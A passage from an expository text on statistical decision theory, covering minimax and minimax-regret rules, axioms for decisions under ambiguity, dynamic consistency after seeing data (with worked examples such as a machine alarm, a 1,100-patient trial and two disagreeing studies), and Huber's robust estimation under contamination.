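|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always repair | 0 | 4 | 4 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
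| Follow the alarm | 2 | 1.2 | 2 | 1.44 | 1.28 |
| Never repair | 10 | 0 | 10 | 3 | 1 |
| Lottery | 1.67 | 1.67 | 1.67 | 1.67 | 1.67 |

If we allow every q from 0 to 1, the lottery is minimax because it has constant risk and is a Bayes rule for q = 7/12, where following the alarm and always repairing have the same average risk.

If records suggest that between 10% and 30% of such machines are worn, the gamma-minimax rule is to follow the alarm. Its average risk is 1.2 + 0.8q, where q is the probability that a machine is worn, so its average risk is highest at q = 0.3. Following the alarm is also the Bayes rule for q = 0.3, so no other rule has a lower worst-case average risk over this range.

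If we are sure that q = 0.1, we should never repair, even when the alarm sounds. But a small error in q could make this the wrong choice, because following the alarm is better once q exceeds 0.13.

Chamberlain notes that the minimax risk is still a useful benchmark when the set of all priors seems too large. Following the alarm is the Bayes rule for any q between 0.13 and 0.58, and its worst-case risk is only 20% above the minimax risk. It is therefore a good choice for someone who has a rough prior but worries that it may be wrong.

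Every distribution in these sets uses the same probabilities of an alarm given the machine's condition. Without this restriction, the test would be useless. Someone who allowed every distribution over the four combinations of condition and test result would have to consider a worn machine that always passes the test. The lowest worst-case expected loss would then be 2.86, achieved by repairing with probability 5/7 whatever the test showed.

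Regret has a matching family of criteria. Halpern and Leung (2013), in *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret*, describe a criterion that takes the highest expected regret over a set of distributions. If the set contains all distributions, the criterion is ordinary minimax regret. If it contains only one, the criterion ranks options by expected utility. They object that any such set sharply separates distributions that count fully from those that do not count at all. In the machine problem, it is hard to say why 0.30 should be possible and 0.31 impossible. They therefore give each distribution a weight between 0 and 1, multiply its expected regret by that weight, and then take the maximum.

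### How the two theories differ

The identity shows that the two theories can give the same ranking, but they start from different information. A statistician starts with P_θ, which might come from the physics of a measuring device or from random sampling, and is uncertain only about θ. Hansen and Sargent, in *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification*, compare the data to a roulette wheel with known odds and the parameter to a horse race. Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms do not specify which parts of a distribution over (θ, x) are objective, so the distributions in C could differ on the test's accuracy as well as the machine's condition.

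The sets also have different sources. *Model Uncertainty* (Marinacci, 2015) follows classical statistics in taking the set of probability models as given by the decision maker's information. In the Gilboa–Schmeidler theorem, we infer C from choices. The statistician's set is easier to criticise, because we can ask whether a certain θ is possible and add or remove it. If C comes from someone's choices, the same question may have no answer, because C may reflect caution as well as information.

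The theories also assume different sets of choices. Gilboa and Schmeidler's theory requires preferences over every act, including one that pays $100 if the machine is worn and the alarm stays silent. No decision rule has this payoff pattern, because the action a rule selects can depend only on the data. Preferences over rules for one test therefore reveal much less than preferences over all acts.

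Finally, a prize in the Gilboa–Schmeidler model has the same utility in every state, while the loss from a statistical action usually depends on θ. The translation treats the loss itself as the outcome, so it assumes that we can compare a loss of 4 on a sound machine with a loss of 10 on a worn one.

### When the lottery is drawn

Uncertainty aversion depends on evaluating a coin toss separately in each state. When a fair coin chose between black and yellow, we averaged over the coin for each possible urn and got a guarantee of 1/3. But we could also evaluate the bet that each side of the coin would give us. Black guarantees nothing and neither does yellow, so the average of the two minimums is 0. In general, for acts f and g with utilities u(f) and u(g),

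min over P of [½E_P u(f) + ½E_P u(g)] ≥ ½ min over P of E_P u(f) + ½ min over P of E_P u(g),

and the two sides are equal only if some distribution is worst for both acts.

The first calculation treats the state as fixed before the coin toss, and the second treats it as if it could depend on the result. Wald's criterion uses the first, as we saw with the commuter's lottery. Someone who used the second would never gain by randomising. A Bayesian gets the same answer from both calculations, because the order of averaging does not matter with a single prior.

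The first calculation seems right if the urn is already full and nobody can change its contents. But the coin helps only if we accept its result. Once it has landed on the side for black, we hold a bet with no guaranteed chance of winning and might want to exchange it for a bet on red.

Ellsberg noticed that coin tosses could interfere with his experiment. In another of his problems, one urn has 50 red and 50 black balls and the other has 100 red and black balls in an unknown proportion. Most people prefer to bet on the first urn, whichever colour they must bet on. If they could choose the colour by tossing a fair coin, the second urn would also give a 1/2 chance of winning. Ellsberg therefore did not let people choose both the urn and the colour.

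### Milnor's axioms for complete ignorance

Axioms for the worst-case criterion are older than the Gilboa–Schmeidler theorem. John Milnor's *Games Against Nature* (1951) studied several criteria for decisions in which nothing is known about the likelihood of the states. It was first a RAND memorandum, and a published version followed in 1954. Puppe and Schlag (2006), in *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent*, list the axioms and outline the proof, which we can follow using an example with small numbers.

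The act (0, 8) pays 0 in the first state and 8 in the second. By *symmetry*, the labels of the states do not matter, so (0, 8) is as good as (8, 0). By *column duplication*, splitting a state into two with identical payoffs changes nothing. Splitting the second state in both acts makes (0, 8, 8) as good as (8, 0, 0), which by symmetry is as good as (0, 0, 8). In every state, (0, 5, 8) pays at least as much as (0, 0, 8) and no more than (0, 8, 8), so it is equally good too. Therefore, only an act's lowest and highest payoffs can matter.

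*Convexity*, Milnor's version of uncertainty aversion, makes the highest payoff irrelevant. Since (0, 0, 8) and (0, 8, 0) are equally good, their half-and-half mixture, (0, 4, 4), is at least as good as either. But (0, 4, 4) is as good as (0, 0, 4), so halving the highest payoff does not make the act worse. Repeating this brings the highest payoff as close to 0 as we like, and by continuity (0, 0, 0) is as good as (0, 0, 8), so only the lowest payoff matters.

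Without convexity, we could also give weight to the best payoff. Leonid Hurwicz proposed this in 1951, ranking options by w × highest payoff + (1 − w) × lowest payoff. Convexity rules out any positive w, because (0, 0, 8) would score 8w and the mixture only 4w. According to *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020), Hurwicz's characterisation appeared before Milnor's paper and used axioms from a discussion paper by Chernoff.

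The proof compares acts by adding others to the menu, so it relies on the independence of irrelevant alternatives. The farmer's choice between wheat and barley violated that axiom. Minimax regret satisfies only a weaker version, under which the ranking must stay the same if the added option is not the sole best one in any state. Sorghum was the sole best crop in a dry year, so the weaker axiom allows the farmer's ranking to change when sorghum is added.

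In return, minimax regret satisfies full independence. Mixing every option on the menu with the same act multiplies every regret by the same number, so the ranking cannot change. Under a related axiom that Milnor used, adding the same amount to every payoff in one state leaves the ranking unchanged. The farmer's profits in wet and dry years were (10, 2) for wheat and (6, 5) for barley. Adding 5 to both dry-year profits gives (10, 7) and (6, 10), so the best profit is now 10 in each year. Maximising the lowest profit then favours wheat, with 7 against 6, just as minimax regret did.

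The table shows which of these axioms each criterion satisfies. The first row is a Bayesian who gives all listed states equal probability.

| Criterion | Symmetry | Column duplication | Convexity | Irrelevant alternatives | Full independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal probabilities | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Worst-case utility | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hurwicz, w above 0 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
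| Worst-case regret | Yes | Yes | Yes | Weakened | Yes |

A Bayesian with unequal probabilities violates symmetry, so symmetry and column duplication are the main assumptions for someone with a prior to dispute. Together, these two assumptions imply that a state counts as much as all the others combined, which may be reasonable for someone who is completely ignorant but is hard for anyone else to accept.

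Puppe and Schlag found that Milnor's argument also requires the payoff ranges in different states to overlap. Suppose every payoff is 0 or 1 in a recession and 10, 20 or 25 in a boom. Symmetry then never applies across the two states, because no payoff can occur in both. A firm that maximises its lowest payoff ignores the boom, but a firm that ignored the recession instead would also satisfy all of Milnor's axioms. They showed that if the ranges overlap, Milnor's axioms together with certainty independence imply the worst-case criterion.

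### Axioms for risk functions and experiments

Milnor's states do not include data. Stoye's *Statistical decisions under ambiguity* (2011) instead applies axioms to risk functions. The probabilities at each θ are objective, so expected utility holds there, and the axioms determine how to combine the results across θ. In this setting, Stoye characterises Bayesian choice, minimax, Hurwicz's criterion, minimax regret and the partial ranking behind admissibility.

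Stoye confirms that the independence axiom selects minimax regret over maximin utility. Certainty independence, which is central to the Gilboa–Schmeidler theorem, is not crucial for the minimax principle. This fits Milnor's proof, which does not use it when all states have the same possible payoffs. We need certainty independence to derive a set of priors of arbitrary size, but other axioms can lead directly to the worst-case criterion.

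In *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, Stoye (2011) identifies ambiguity with failures of the independence of irrelevant alternatives. A person with one prior would rank wheat and barley the same way whether or not sorghum was also an option, so a ranking that reverses when sorghum is added or removed is evidence of ambiguity.

In Furtado's framework, a statistician chooses a rule together with an experiment, such as a rule for approving a policy and a trial of 50 people. The basic axioms require that only the probabilities of each action at each θ matter, that the statistician follows expected utility when θ is known, and that a choice that is better at every θ is better overall. If two choices differ at only one θ, their ranking must also not depend on what they share at the other values of θ. With completeness and continuity, these axioms imply that the statistician ranks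 risk functions by some continuous measure that never falls when expected utility rises at any θ.

Three further choices of axioms separate the criteria:

- Bayesian choice requires that mixing two rules with any third rule leaves their ranking unchanged, along with a technical continuity condition.
- Minimising the worst average risk over a set of priors requires a preference for hedging, and allows mixing only with rules of constant risk to leave the ranking unchanged.
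- The worst-case criterion adds symmetry, which treats all sets of parameter values as equally plausible. A prize for an urn with no black balls must be as good as the same prize for an urn with at least one.

Minimax regret does not fit this scheme, because its ranking depends on the menu and so is not a single preference.

Furtado also argues that a policymaker who uses different significance levels for different sample sizes violates the basic axioms. This seems mistaken. Suppose a Bayesian must decide whether a normal mean is 0 or 1, with equal priors, equal losses and a variance of 1 per observation. The best rule is to choose 1 when the sample mean exceeds 1/2. Its probability of wrongly rejecting 0 is 16% with 4 observations and 2.3% with 16, yet the Bayesian satisfies every axiom. Furtado's argument swaps the error rates of the two tests, but one of the resulting pairs is better than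 any test can achieve at its sample size.

Another difficulty is how to define constant risk. Furtado infers it from choices, treating a rule as constant if it is equivalent to a fixed lottery between the best and worst actions at each θ. The best action then has the same score at every θ, and so does the worst. In the machine example, running a worn machine and repairing a sound one would count as equally bad, although the first has a loss of 10 and the second a loss of 4. The minimax lottery on this scale follows the alarm with probability 10/11 and otherwise never repairs. Its worst-case risk in the original units is 2.73, compared with 1.67 for the lottery we found earlier. To justify the earlier lottery, we have to assume the losses are already comparable across θ, as Stoye does by starting from risk functions.

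## Whether to keep to the rule after seeing the data

The criteria compared so far rank whole rules before anyone has seen the data. Once the data arrive, only the action the rule prescribes for that data set still matters, and that action may look wrong. Someone using worst-case risk then has to decide whether to take it anyway, a decision a Bayesian never faces.

### With one prior, planning and deciding agree

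Suppose we give the machine from the last section a 30% chance of being worn. Running a worn machine loses 10 and repairing a sound one loses 4, so repair is better when the probability of wear exceeds 2/7, or about 0.29. An alarm raises the probability of wear to 0.53, and silence lowers it to 0.11. We would therefore repair after an alarm and not after silence, which is also the rule we would have chosen before the test.

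The two decisions agree because the average risk under a prior π is a sum over data sets,

r(π, δ) = Σ m(x) · E_π[L(θ, δ(x)) | x],

where m(x) is the probability of x under π. The action for each data set appears in only one term, so we minimise the sum by minimising the expected loss separately for every x. Decision theorists call this agreement *dynamic consistency*. They call the stage after the data but before anyone learns θ the *interim* stage.

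### With every prior, the data rule nothing out

Worst-case risk does not split up this way, because it takes the supremum over θ after averaging over the data. Worst-case risk is also the highest average risk over all priors, so we could try to get an interim version by updating each prior on the data and taking the highest expected loss over the resulting posteriors.

In the machine example, an alarm changes a prior probability q of wear to 0.8q/(0.3 + 0.5q). As q runs from 0 to 1, so does the updated probability, and the same is true after silence. The set of posteriors is therefore the same as the set of priors. If we chose by minimax after seeing the result, we would ignore the test, and our worst-case expected loss would be 2.86, as it was in the last section when we doubted the test's accuracy. The minimax lottery we chose before the test guarantees an expected loss of at most 1.67.

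As *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* points out, this happens whenever the data are possible under every θ. If a coin lands heads 99 times in 100, the probability of heads could still be 0.01, and the estimate with the best worst case is still 1/2. Data that are impossible under some value of θ rule that value out, but the remaining values all count as much as before.

Giacomini, Kitagawa and Uhlig (2019), in *Estimation Under Ambiguity*, report no consensus on how to update a set of priors. One option is to update every prior, but if every prior is allowed, we learn nothing from the data. They describe an opposite extreme that keeps only the priors that best predicted the data. If every prior is allowed, this amounts to treating the maximum likelihood estimate as exact. After one toss that lands heads, we would be certain that the coin always does, which a single toss doesn't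 justify.

### Updating the least favourable prior

Cheaheon Lim and Yechan Park's *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* starts instead from the least favourable prior. When a minimax rule is the Bayes rule for such a prior, the term-by-term argument above applies to it. The rule's action is then optimal for someone who has updated that prior on the data, except possibly on data sets to which the prior gives probability zero. This holds for both loss and regret.

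Nobody has to believe a least favourable prior, so Lim and Park propose checking, after seeing the data, whether a reasonable person could hold the posterior that this prior leads to. If not, we have no interim reason to take the rule's action.

For 100 tosses of a coin, the least favourable prior we found was Beta(5, 5). If 50 tosses land heads, the posterior is centred on 1/2 and nobody would object to it. If none land heads, the minimax estimate is 5/110, or about 0.045. That might be acceptable for a coin, but an engineer who had tested 100 aircraft parts without a failure would be unlikely to have started from a prior centred on a failure rate of 1/2.

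### A trial of 1,100 patients

The check fails badly in an example from the conclusion of Stoye's 2009 article on treatment choice. A fair coin assigns each of 1,100 patients to an old treatment or a new one, with these results:

| | Successes | Failures | Success rate | Successes minus failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old treatment | 550 | 450 | 55% | 100 |
| New treatment | 99 | 1 | 99% | 98 |

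The new treatment's success rate is 44 percentage points higher, with a standard error of about 1.9 points. But the minimax-regret rule for this design picks the treatment with the larger number in the last column, so it keeps the old one.

Stoye's proof uses a prior with two equally likely states. In one, the old treatment succeeds 51.15% of the time and the new one 48.85%, and in the other these rates are swapped. Under this prior, a success on the new treatment and a failure on the old one are equally strong evidence for the new treatment. The trial has 99 + 450 = 549 such results, and 1 + 550 = 551 results that favour the old treatment. The posterior probability that the old treatment is better is therefore 52%, so someone with this prior would keep the old treatment. They would have to believe that a treatment with a success rate of at most 51.15% had succeeded 99 times in 100, which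 has a probability of about 1 in 10²⁷.

Choosing another least favourable prior does not help, because they all put their whole weight on a single difference between the success rates. Lim and Park calculate it as about 0.023 for 1,100 patients. This is the difference at which the rule's regret is highest. As in the normal case, it is about three-quarters of a standard error, which the trial can barely detect. No data can shift the weight to another difference, so even if the observed difference is 44 points, the posterior still puts all its weight on a true difference of about 2.3 points.

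The example is weaker evidence because it relies on an extremely unlikely split of patients. The probability that a fair coin would divide 1,100 patients into groups of 1,000 and 100 is below 10⁻¹⁸⁰, whatever the treatments' success rates. Anyone who saw this split would conclude that the coin was not fair, and the rule's guarantee assumes a fair coin.

Milder versions of the problem do occur with ordinary splits. Let N₁ and N₀ be the numbers of patients on the new and old treatments. The rule adopts the new treatment when

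N₀ × (difference in success rates) + (N₁ − N₀) × (new treatment's success rate − 1/2)

is positive. The second term is zero when the groups are equal, and otherwise it shifts the threshold for adoption. With 1,000 patients and success rates near 95%, a typical imbalance of 32 patients shifts the threshold by about 0.03, or two standard errors. In simulations of trials of this size, Lim and Park found that the rule sometimes kept the old treatment when a 5% test favoured the new one, particularly when success rates were close to 0 or 1.

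Lim and Park also applied the minimax-regret rule to an experiment with 500 men in Saudi Arabia. The experimenters told half of the men how many others supported women working outside the home, then offered every man a choice between a cash bonus and signing his wife up for a job-matching service. The sign-up rate was 32% with the information and 23.5% without it. Lim and Park divided the men into many overlapping subgroups and found 18 in which the rule withheld the information although a one-sided test favoured giving it. The test was significant at the 5% level in two of these and only at the 10% level in the rest. In one of the two, 7 of 30 informed men signed up, compared with 1 of 16 others. Sign-ups minus refusals came to −16 for the informed men and −14 for the others, so the rule withheld the information.

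With so many subgroups, some of these test results are probably due to chance. The rule also led to the opposite mistake, providing the information in some subgroups where the information's estimated effect was negative.

We could have found this fault before seeing any data by comparing the rule with an alternative over the whole parameter space. The rule's regret depends only on the difference between the success rates. With 1,100 patients, it picks the worse treatment about 22% of the time whether the true rates are 95% and 97.3% or 48.85% and 51.15%. Picking the treatment with the higher success rate in the trial would be wrong about 2% of the time in the first case and 22% in the second. Like the minimax estimate of a coin's bias, the rule does much worse than the alternative where the problem is easy and only very slightly better where it is hard.

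### Two studies that disagree

Lim and Park's second example is harder to dismiss as the result of a very unlikely sample. We have to decide whether to introduce a policy in a target population, using independent estimates of its effect in two other populations. Each estimate is normally distributed with a standard error of 1. The policy's effect in the target population may differ from its effect in the first population by up to 2 and from its effect in the second by up to 1.

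For these numbers, a minimax-regret rule is to adopt the policy when the second estimate is at least zero, whatever the first is. If the first estimate is 5 and the second is −0.05, the rule is to reject the policy. But if the policy were harmful in the target population, its effect in the first population would be below 2, and the estimate of 5 would be at least three standard errors too high.

Every least favourable prior puts all its weight on two cases. In one, the effect is 1.13 in the target and 0.13 in the second population. In the other, the effects are −1.13 and −0.13. The effect in the first population is then at most 3.13, and Lim and Park note that an estimate of 5 is nearly two standard errors above that maximum.

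The true discrepancy is larger. The rule never uses the first estimate, so it can be a Bayes rule only if that estimate has the same distribution in both cases. The effect in the first population must therefore be within 2 of both 1.13 and −1.13, so it must lie between −0.87 and 0.87. An estimate of 5 is more than four standard errors above this range.

These data also fit the original assumptions rather poorly. Under those assumptions, the true effects in the two study populations can differ by at most 3, but the estimates differ by 5.05. A difference this large has a probability of at most about 7%, which is unusual, but most people would not reject the model because of it.

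### The conditionality objection and the reply to it

Some statisticians object to any criterion that averages over samples that did not occur. Under the principle of conditionality, our conclusions should depend on the data we observed, not on data we might have observed instead. Under the closely related likelihood principle, all the information an observation gives about θ is in the likelihood function, the probability of the actual data at each θ. The statistician Allan Birnbaum showed in 1962 that the likelihood principle is equivalent to conditionality combined with the principle that a sufficient statistic contains all the information in the data.

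The 1,100-patient trial shows why conditionality is attractive. A coin determined the group sizes, and it had nothing to do with how well the treatments work. Once we know that 100 patients received the new treatment, it seems irrelevant that 550 might have received it. But the minimax-regret rule averages over all the splits the coin could have produced.

Giang and Shenoy (2013), in *Statistical Decisions Using Likelihood Information Without Prior Probabilities*, make two complaints against Wald: that the risk function has no special role for the observed data, and that the minimax rule ignores the information in them. They illustrate the second complaint with a manufacturer who services faulty travel clocks. The manufacturer pays $0.20 to clean a clock and $0.50 to replace its works. Cleaning does not help when the works are damaged, so the manufacturer then has to pay for both, a total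 of $0.70. The customer reports one of three symptoms:

| | Stopped | Keeps poor time | Runs briefly | Cost if always cleaned | Cost if always replaced | Cost if replaced only when stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock needs cleaning | 10% | 40% | 50% | $0.20 | $0.50 | $0.23 |
| Works are damaged | 70% | 20% | 10% | $0.70 | $0.50 | $0.56 |

Under the minimax rule, the repairer replaces the works in every clock, whatever the customer reports. Giang and Shenoy's method, which uses only the likelihoods and a scale of preferences, calls for this only when the clock has stopped.

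This example illustrates Savage's objection to worst-case loss, and judging rules by worst-case regret instead avoids the problem. Among rules that don't randomise, replacing the works only in stopped clocks also has the lowest worst-case regret, $0.06. The complaint about conditionality is more general, because it applies to regret as well, as the trial and the two studies show.

The main reply is that only a rule chosen in advance can come with a guarantee. *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities* (Grünwald and Halpern, 2014) explains this with two games against a bookie, who chooses a probability distribution from a given set. In the first game, the bookie chooses before the data arrive, and the rule that was minimax beforehand is still the right one afterwards. In the second, the bookie sees the data before choosing, and we should apply the worst-case criterion again after seeing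 the data. A treatment's true success rate does not change in response to a trial, so the first game seems the better model for most statistical problems.

But the first game gives us a reason to take a particular action only if the data could plausibly have come from the bookie's best strategy, the least favourable prior, and the trial's data could not. The rule's guarantee still holds as an average over all the samples that might have occurred, but someone who cares about the patients to be treated next has little reason to value that average.

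Committing to the rule is the simplest remedy for inconsistency, and sometimes its benefits outweigh its drawbacks. A regulator who publishes an approval rule and then departs from it loses the rule's worst-case guarantee and gives companies a reason to lobby for exceptions. But commitment sometimes requires us to take an action that nearly everybody, including us, thinks is wrong.

We can often reduce this drawback by writing the exceptions into the rule in advance. In the two-study problem, we could adopt the policy whenever the first estimate is above 3.96, reject it whenever that estimate is below −3.96, and otherwise follow the second study. This raises the worst-case regret only from 0.507 to at most 0.510. If the true effects are 3.1 in the first population, 0.1 in the second and 1.1 in the target, the probability of wrongly rejecting the policy falls from 46% to 37%. Anyone who expects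 to override a rule after certain results should therefore calculate the rule's risk with those overrides included.

### Sets of priors that are closed under updating

A smaller set of priors lets us learn from the data, but the decision we plan before seeing the data can still conflict with the one we prefer afterwards. Suppose the probability that the machine is worn lies between 0.1 and 0.3. Before the test, the gamma-minimax rule is to repair exactly when the alarm sounds, and its highest average risk is 1.44. After an alarm, the updated probability of wear lies between 0.23 and 0.53. Minimising the worst expected loss over this range means repairing with a probability of only 5/7. If we do this after an alarm and leave the machine alone after silence, the highest average risk rises to 1.89.

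The worst prior has changed. Before the test, one value of q had to apply to both results, and the worst for our rule was 0.3. After an alarm, the worst value for repairing the machine is 0.1, because the repair is most likely to be unnecessary at that value.

Grünwald and Halpern give a starker example. We have to predict whether Y is 0 or 1, knowing only that it is 1 with probability 2/3. Before predicting, we see another variable X, whose relationship to Y is unknown. The minimax rule chosen before seeing X is to predict 1 whatever X turns out to be, which is wrong a third of the time. But after either value of X, the probability that Y is 1 could be anything from 0 to 1, so under the worst-case criterion we should now toss a fair coin. We know in advance that this will happen whatever we see. Statisticians call such a widening of the range of probabilities *dilation*.

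The remedy is to use a *rectangular* set of distributions. A set is rectangular if we can combine the probabilities of the observations from one distribution in the set with a posterior for each observation from any distribution in the set, and the result always belongs to the set. Grünwald and Halpern prove that, in finite problems with such a set, every rule that is minimax after seeing the data is also minimax before seeing it. The converse also holds if every distribution in the set gives every observation a positive probability.

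If a set is not rectangular, we can enlarge it until it is. Bastianello, Faro and Santos (2021), in *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality*, describe this as adding experts to a panel until we reach the smallest rectangular set that contains the original.

The new experts may hold views that we have good reason to reject. In the prediction problem, one posterior makes Y certain to be 0 when X is 0, and another makes Y certain to be 0 when X is 1. Combining them gives an expert who thinks that Y is always 0, although we know that it is 1 two-thirds of the time. In the machine problem, one of the new experts thinks that the alarm catches only 53% of worn machines, although we know that it catches 80%. If we start with the set of all priors and enlarge it, the test becomes useless and the worst-case loss returns to 2.86.

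*Partially Identified Ambiguity* (Lim, 2026) shows that enlarging the set can also change how we value options that do not depend on the data. Suppose a policy's effect in a study population is equally likely to be −2 or 2, and its effect in the target population differs from this by at most 1. Suppose also that we believe the target effect is zero on average. Adopting the policy regardless of the study is then worth exactly 0.

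Now suppose the study will reveal the exact effect in its own population. After a result of −2, the target effect could be as low as −3, and after a result of 2 it could be as low as 1. The average of these worst cases is −1, so the same option looks worse just because we plan to evaluate it again later. Combining the two worst cases contradicts our belief that the target effect is zero on average. If the study identifies the right value only with probability p, the option is worth 1 − 2p, so it looks worse as the study becomes more accurate.

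Lim proves that enlarging the set leaves the priors for θ unchanged only if there is a single prior for everything the data can reveal and the possible beliefs about the rest vary separately for each thing the data could reveal. Lim argues that we should use the worst case after seeing the data only when this condition holds. Giacomini and colleagues use sets of this kind and note a further advantage: all the priors in the set predict the data equally well, so the worst case after seeing the data cannot come from a prior that fits them badly. But someone who turned to worst-case risk because they had no prior for the treatments' success rates cannot use this remedy, since a trial reveals those rates.

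### Taking the worst case over a confidence set

Another remedy is to use the data to narrow the parameter space directly. In what Manski calls as-if decisions with a set estimate, we compute a set of plausible parameter values from the data and act as if the true value were in it. We can then minimise the highest regret over that set.

In the 1,100-patient trial, a 95% confidence interval for the difference in success rates runs from about 0.40 to 0.48. The new treatment is better throughout this interval, so adopting it has no regret there. For the two studies, we widen each 95% interval by the largest possible difference between that study's population and the target. The widened interval for the target effect runs from 1.04 to 8.96 in the first study and from −3.01 to 2.91 in the second. The two intervals overlap from 1.04 to 2.91, where the effect is positive, so we adopt the policy.

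When an interval includes zero, minimising the highest regret over it means adopting the policy if the midpoint is positive. In the Saudi experiment, we would therefore give the information to all 18 subgroups, because its estimated effect is positive in each. The confidence level makes no difference, because the interval is symmetric around the estimate. It would matter if we used worst-case loss instead of regret, because we would then adopt a policy only if the whole interval was above zero, which is a conventional significance test.

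This method is easy to use and gives sensible answers in both examples, but it does not minimise worst-case risk. It treats all values inside the set as equally serious possibilities and ignores those outside, even if the loss there would be enormous. It also does not fully meet the conditionality objection, because a 95% confidence level is an average over samples that did not occur.

### Criteria that need a distribution for the data

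Lim and Park give such methods a justification before the data as well. For each possible data set x, we choose in advance a set Q_x of distributions over θ that we would use if x occurred. We also choose a probability m(x) for each data set. We then pick the rule that minimises

Σ m(x) · sup over π in Q_x of E_π[L(θ, δ(x))],

or the same expression with regret in place of loss. As with a single prior, the action for each data set appears in only one term, so planning ahead and deciding on the day agree. If Q_x contains every distribution over a confidence set, the result is an as-if decision. If it contains only the posterior from one prior, and m comes from the same prior, the result is the Bayes rule.

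The obvious drawback is that someone who could not supply a prior for θ now has to supply a distribution m for the data. Lim and Park argue that this is often easier. An economist evaluating a cash-transfer programme may have no prior over all the ways it could affect people, but may know from past studies what results are likely. Also, m does not affect the chosen action when every rule is available. It matters when we have to choose among a limited set of rules, or decide in advance whether a study is worth its cost.

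More importantly, we lose the guarantee that worst-case risk provides. Worst-case risk uses the sampling distributions P_θ to limit a rule's expected loss at every θ, but m and Q_x need not agree with those distributions. The criterion based on m and Q_x is dynamically consistent however badly Q_x is chosen, so its consistency is no evidence that the rule will perform well. We still have to compute the rule's risk function to find out.

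## When the true distribution may lie outside the model

Worst-case risk is a supremum over Θ, so its guarantee covers only data that come from some P_θ in the model. The sample mean of n normal observations with variance 1 has risk 1/n whatever the mean is. But suppose an instrument sometimes fails, so that 5% of the observations come from a normal distribution with the same mean and ten times the standard deviation. The variance of an observation is then 0.95 + 0.05 × 100 = 5.95, so the sample mean has risk 5.95/n, almost six times the worst case under the model.

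To cover such cases, we can let Nature choose the distribution of the data as well as θ. We have to limit this choice, because if the data could have any distribution at every θ, they would be useless, as the alarm was when we doubted its accuracy. We can restrict Nature to a set of permitted distributions or impose a penalty for leaving the model.

### A normal model with bad observations

In 1964 the statistician Peter Huber solved a version of this problem in which each observation is θ plus an error with distribution

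F = (1 − ε)Φ + εH.

Here Φ is the standard normal distribution, ε is a known fraction, and H is any symmetric distribution. Donoho and Montanari's *Variance Breakdown of Huber (M)-estimators* (2015) describes the problem as a game in which the statistician picks an estimator and Nature picks F. The statistician's loss is the estimator's asymptotic variance, the limit of n times its variance as the sample size n grows.

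The payoff is not the risk at a fixed n, because that would make the problem hopeless. All n observations are contaminated with probability εⁿ, and Nature can place contaminated values arbitrarily far away. Any estimator that always lies within the range of the data, including the median, therefore has infinite worst-case squared error.

Huber considered estimators t that solve Σψ(xᵢ − t) = 0 for some function ψ. The choice ψ(x) = x gives the mean, and the sign of x gives the median. Under regularity conditions, the asymptotic variance is E_F[ψ²]/(E_F[ψ′])². For the mean this is the variance of F, which has no upper limit. But if ψ always lies between −k and k, as Loh (2025), in *Short course on robust statistics*, shows, the asymptotic variance is at most

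[(1 − ε)E_Φ[ψ²] + εk²] / [(1 − ε)E_Φ[ψ′]]².

The minimax choice is ψ(x) = x for x between −k and k, with larger values cut to k and smaller ones to −k. The cut-off k solves

2φ(k)/k − 2Φ(−k) = ε/(1 − ε),

where φ is the standard normal density. For ε = 0.05, k is about 1.40. If five observations are −1, −0.5, 0.2, 0.8 and 10, the mean is 1.9 and Huber's estimate is 0.225. Changing the 10 to 1,000 moves the mean to 199.9 and leaves Huber's estimate where it was.

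The proof uses a saddle point, as in the game against Nature, with a least favourable distribution in place of a least favourable prior. No well-behaved estimator has an asymptotic variance below 1/I(F), where I(F) is the Fisher information, so the least favourable distribution is the F with the least information. Its density is the normal density multiplied by 1 − ε between −k and k, with exponential tails outside. Huber's estimator is the maximum likelihood estimator for this distribution. No other F gives the estimator a larger asymptotic variance, because contamination increases the variance most when it lies outside that interval, however far outside, and the least favourable distribution already has all its contamination there.

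The table gives asymptotic variances for ε = 0.05. In the middle column, the contaminated observations have three times the normal standard deviation.

| Estimator | No contamination | Mild contamination | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.00 | 1.40 | Infinite |
| Median | 1.57 | 1.68 | 1.74 |
| Huber, k = 1.40 | 1.05 | 1.17 | 1.26 |

Protection costs 5% if the normal model is exactly right, which seems a very good bargain.

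The assumption that H is symmetric matters. If all the contaminated values lie far out on one side, Huber's estimator has a bias of about 0.088, which does not shrink as n grows. Loh shows that the median has the smallest worst-case bias of any estimator that shifts with the data, which is 0.066 here. By my calculation, the median also has the lower mean squared error under this contamination with more than about 150 observations. Fraiman, Yohai and Zamar (2001), in *Optimal Robust M-Estimates of Location*, extend Huber's approach to asymmetric contamination by minimising functions of both bias and variance.

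In regression, the protection also depends on the number of observations per parameter, m. Donoho and Montanari let the numbers of observations and parameters grow together, with normally distributed predictors, and find that the best worst-case variance for Huber's estimator is

1/(I − 1/m),

where I is the least Fisher information that contamination can produce. At ε = 0.05, I is 0.796. The variance is 1.68 with five observations per parameter and 3.38 with two. When mI is 1 or less, the worst case is infinite for every k, and with two observations per parameter this happens once ε reaches about 0.192. In their simulations with 500 observations and 250 parameters, moving the contaminated errors from a distance of 10 to 100 left the standard error near 1.9 when ε was 0.05, but raised it from 5.6 to 37.9 when ε was 0.1875.

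### Subtracting a penalty

Huber's Nature may use any distribution in a set and none outside it. Andrews, Li and Shang (2026), in *Misspecification-Averse Estimation*, study a more general criterion, which scores a rule by

V(δ) = sup over θ of sup over P of {E_P[L(θ, δ(X))] − c_θ(P)}.

P can be any distribution of the data. The penalty c_θ(P) is never negative, and it is zero when P is the model's own distribution P_θ. Rearranging shows that, for every θ and P, the expected loss is at most V(δ) + c_θ(P). This guarantee holds even when P lies outside the model, but it weakens as P becomes less plausible.

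This makes sense only if θ still means something when the model is wrong. The average effect of a drug does, but a parameter of an assumed utility function may not. *You've Got to Be Efficient* (Adusumilli, 2026) gives the example of an official who must decide whether to approve a drug for the whole United States after a trial held only in Pennsylvania. The effect in Pennsylvania may differ from the national effect. A more flexible model of the Pennsylvania data would not fix that, because each patient either recovers or does not, so the form of the distribution is already known.

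Three kinds of penalty correspond to three attitudes towards the model.

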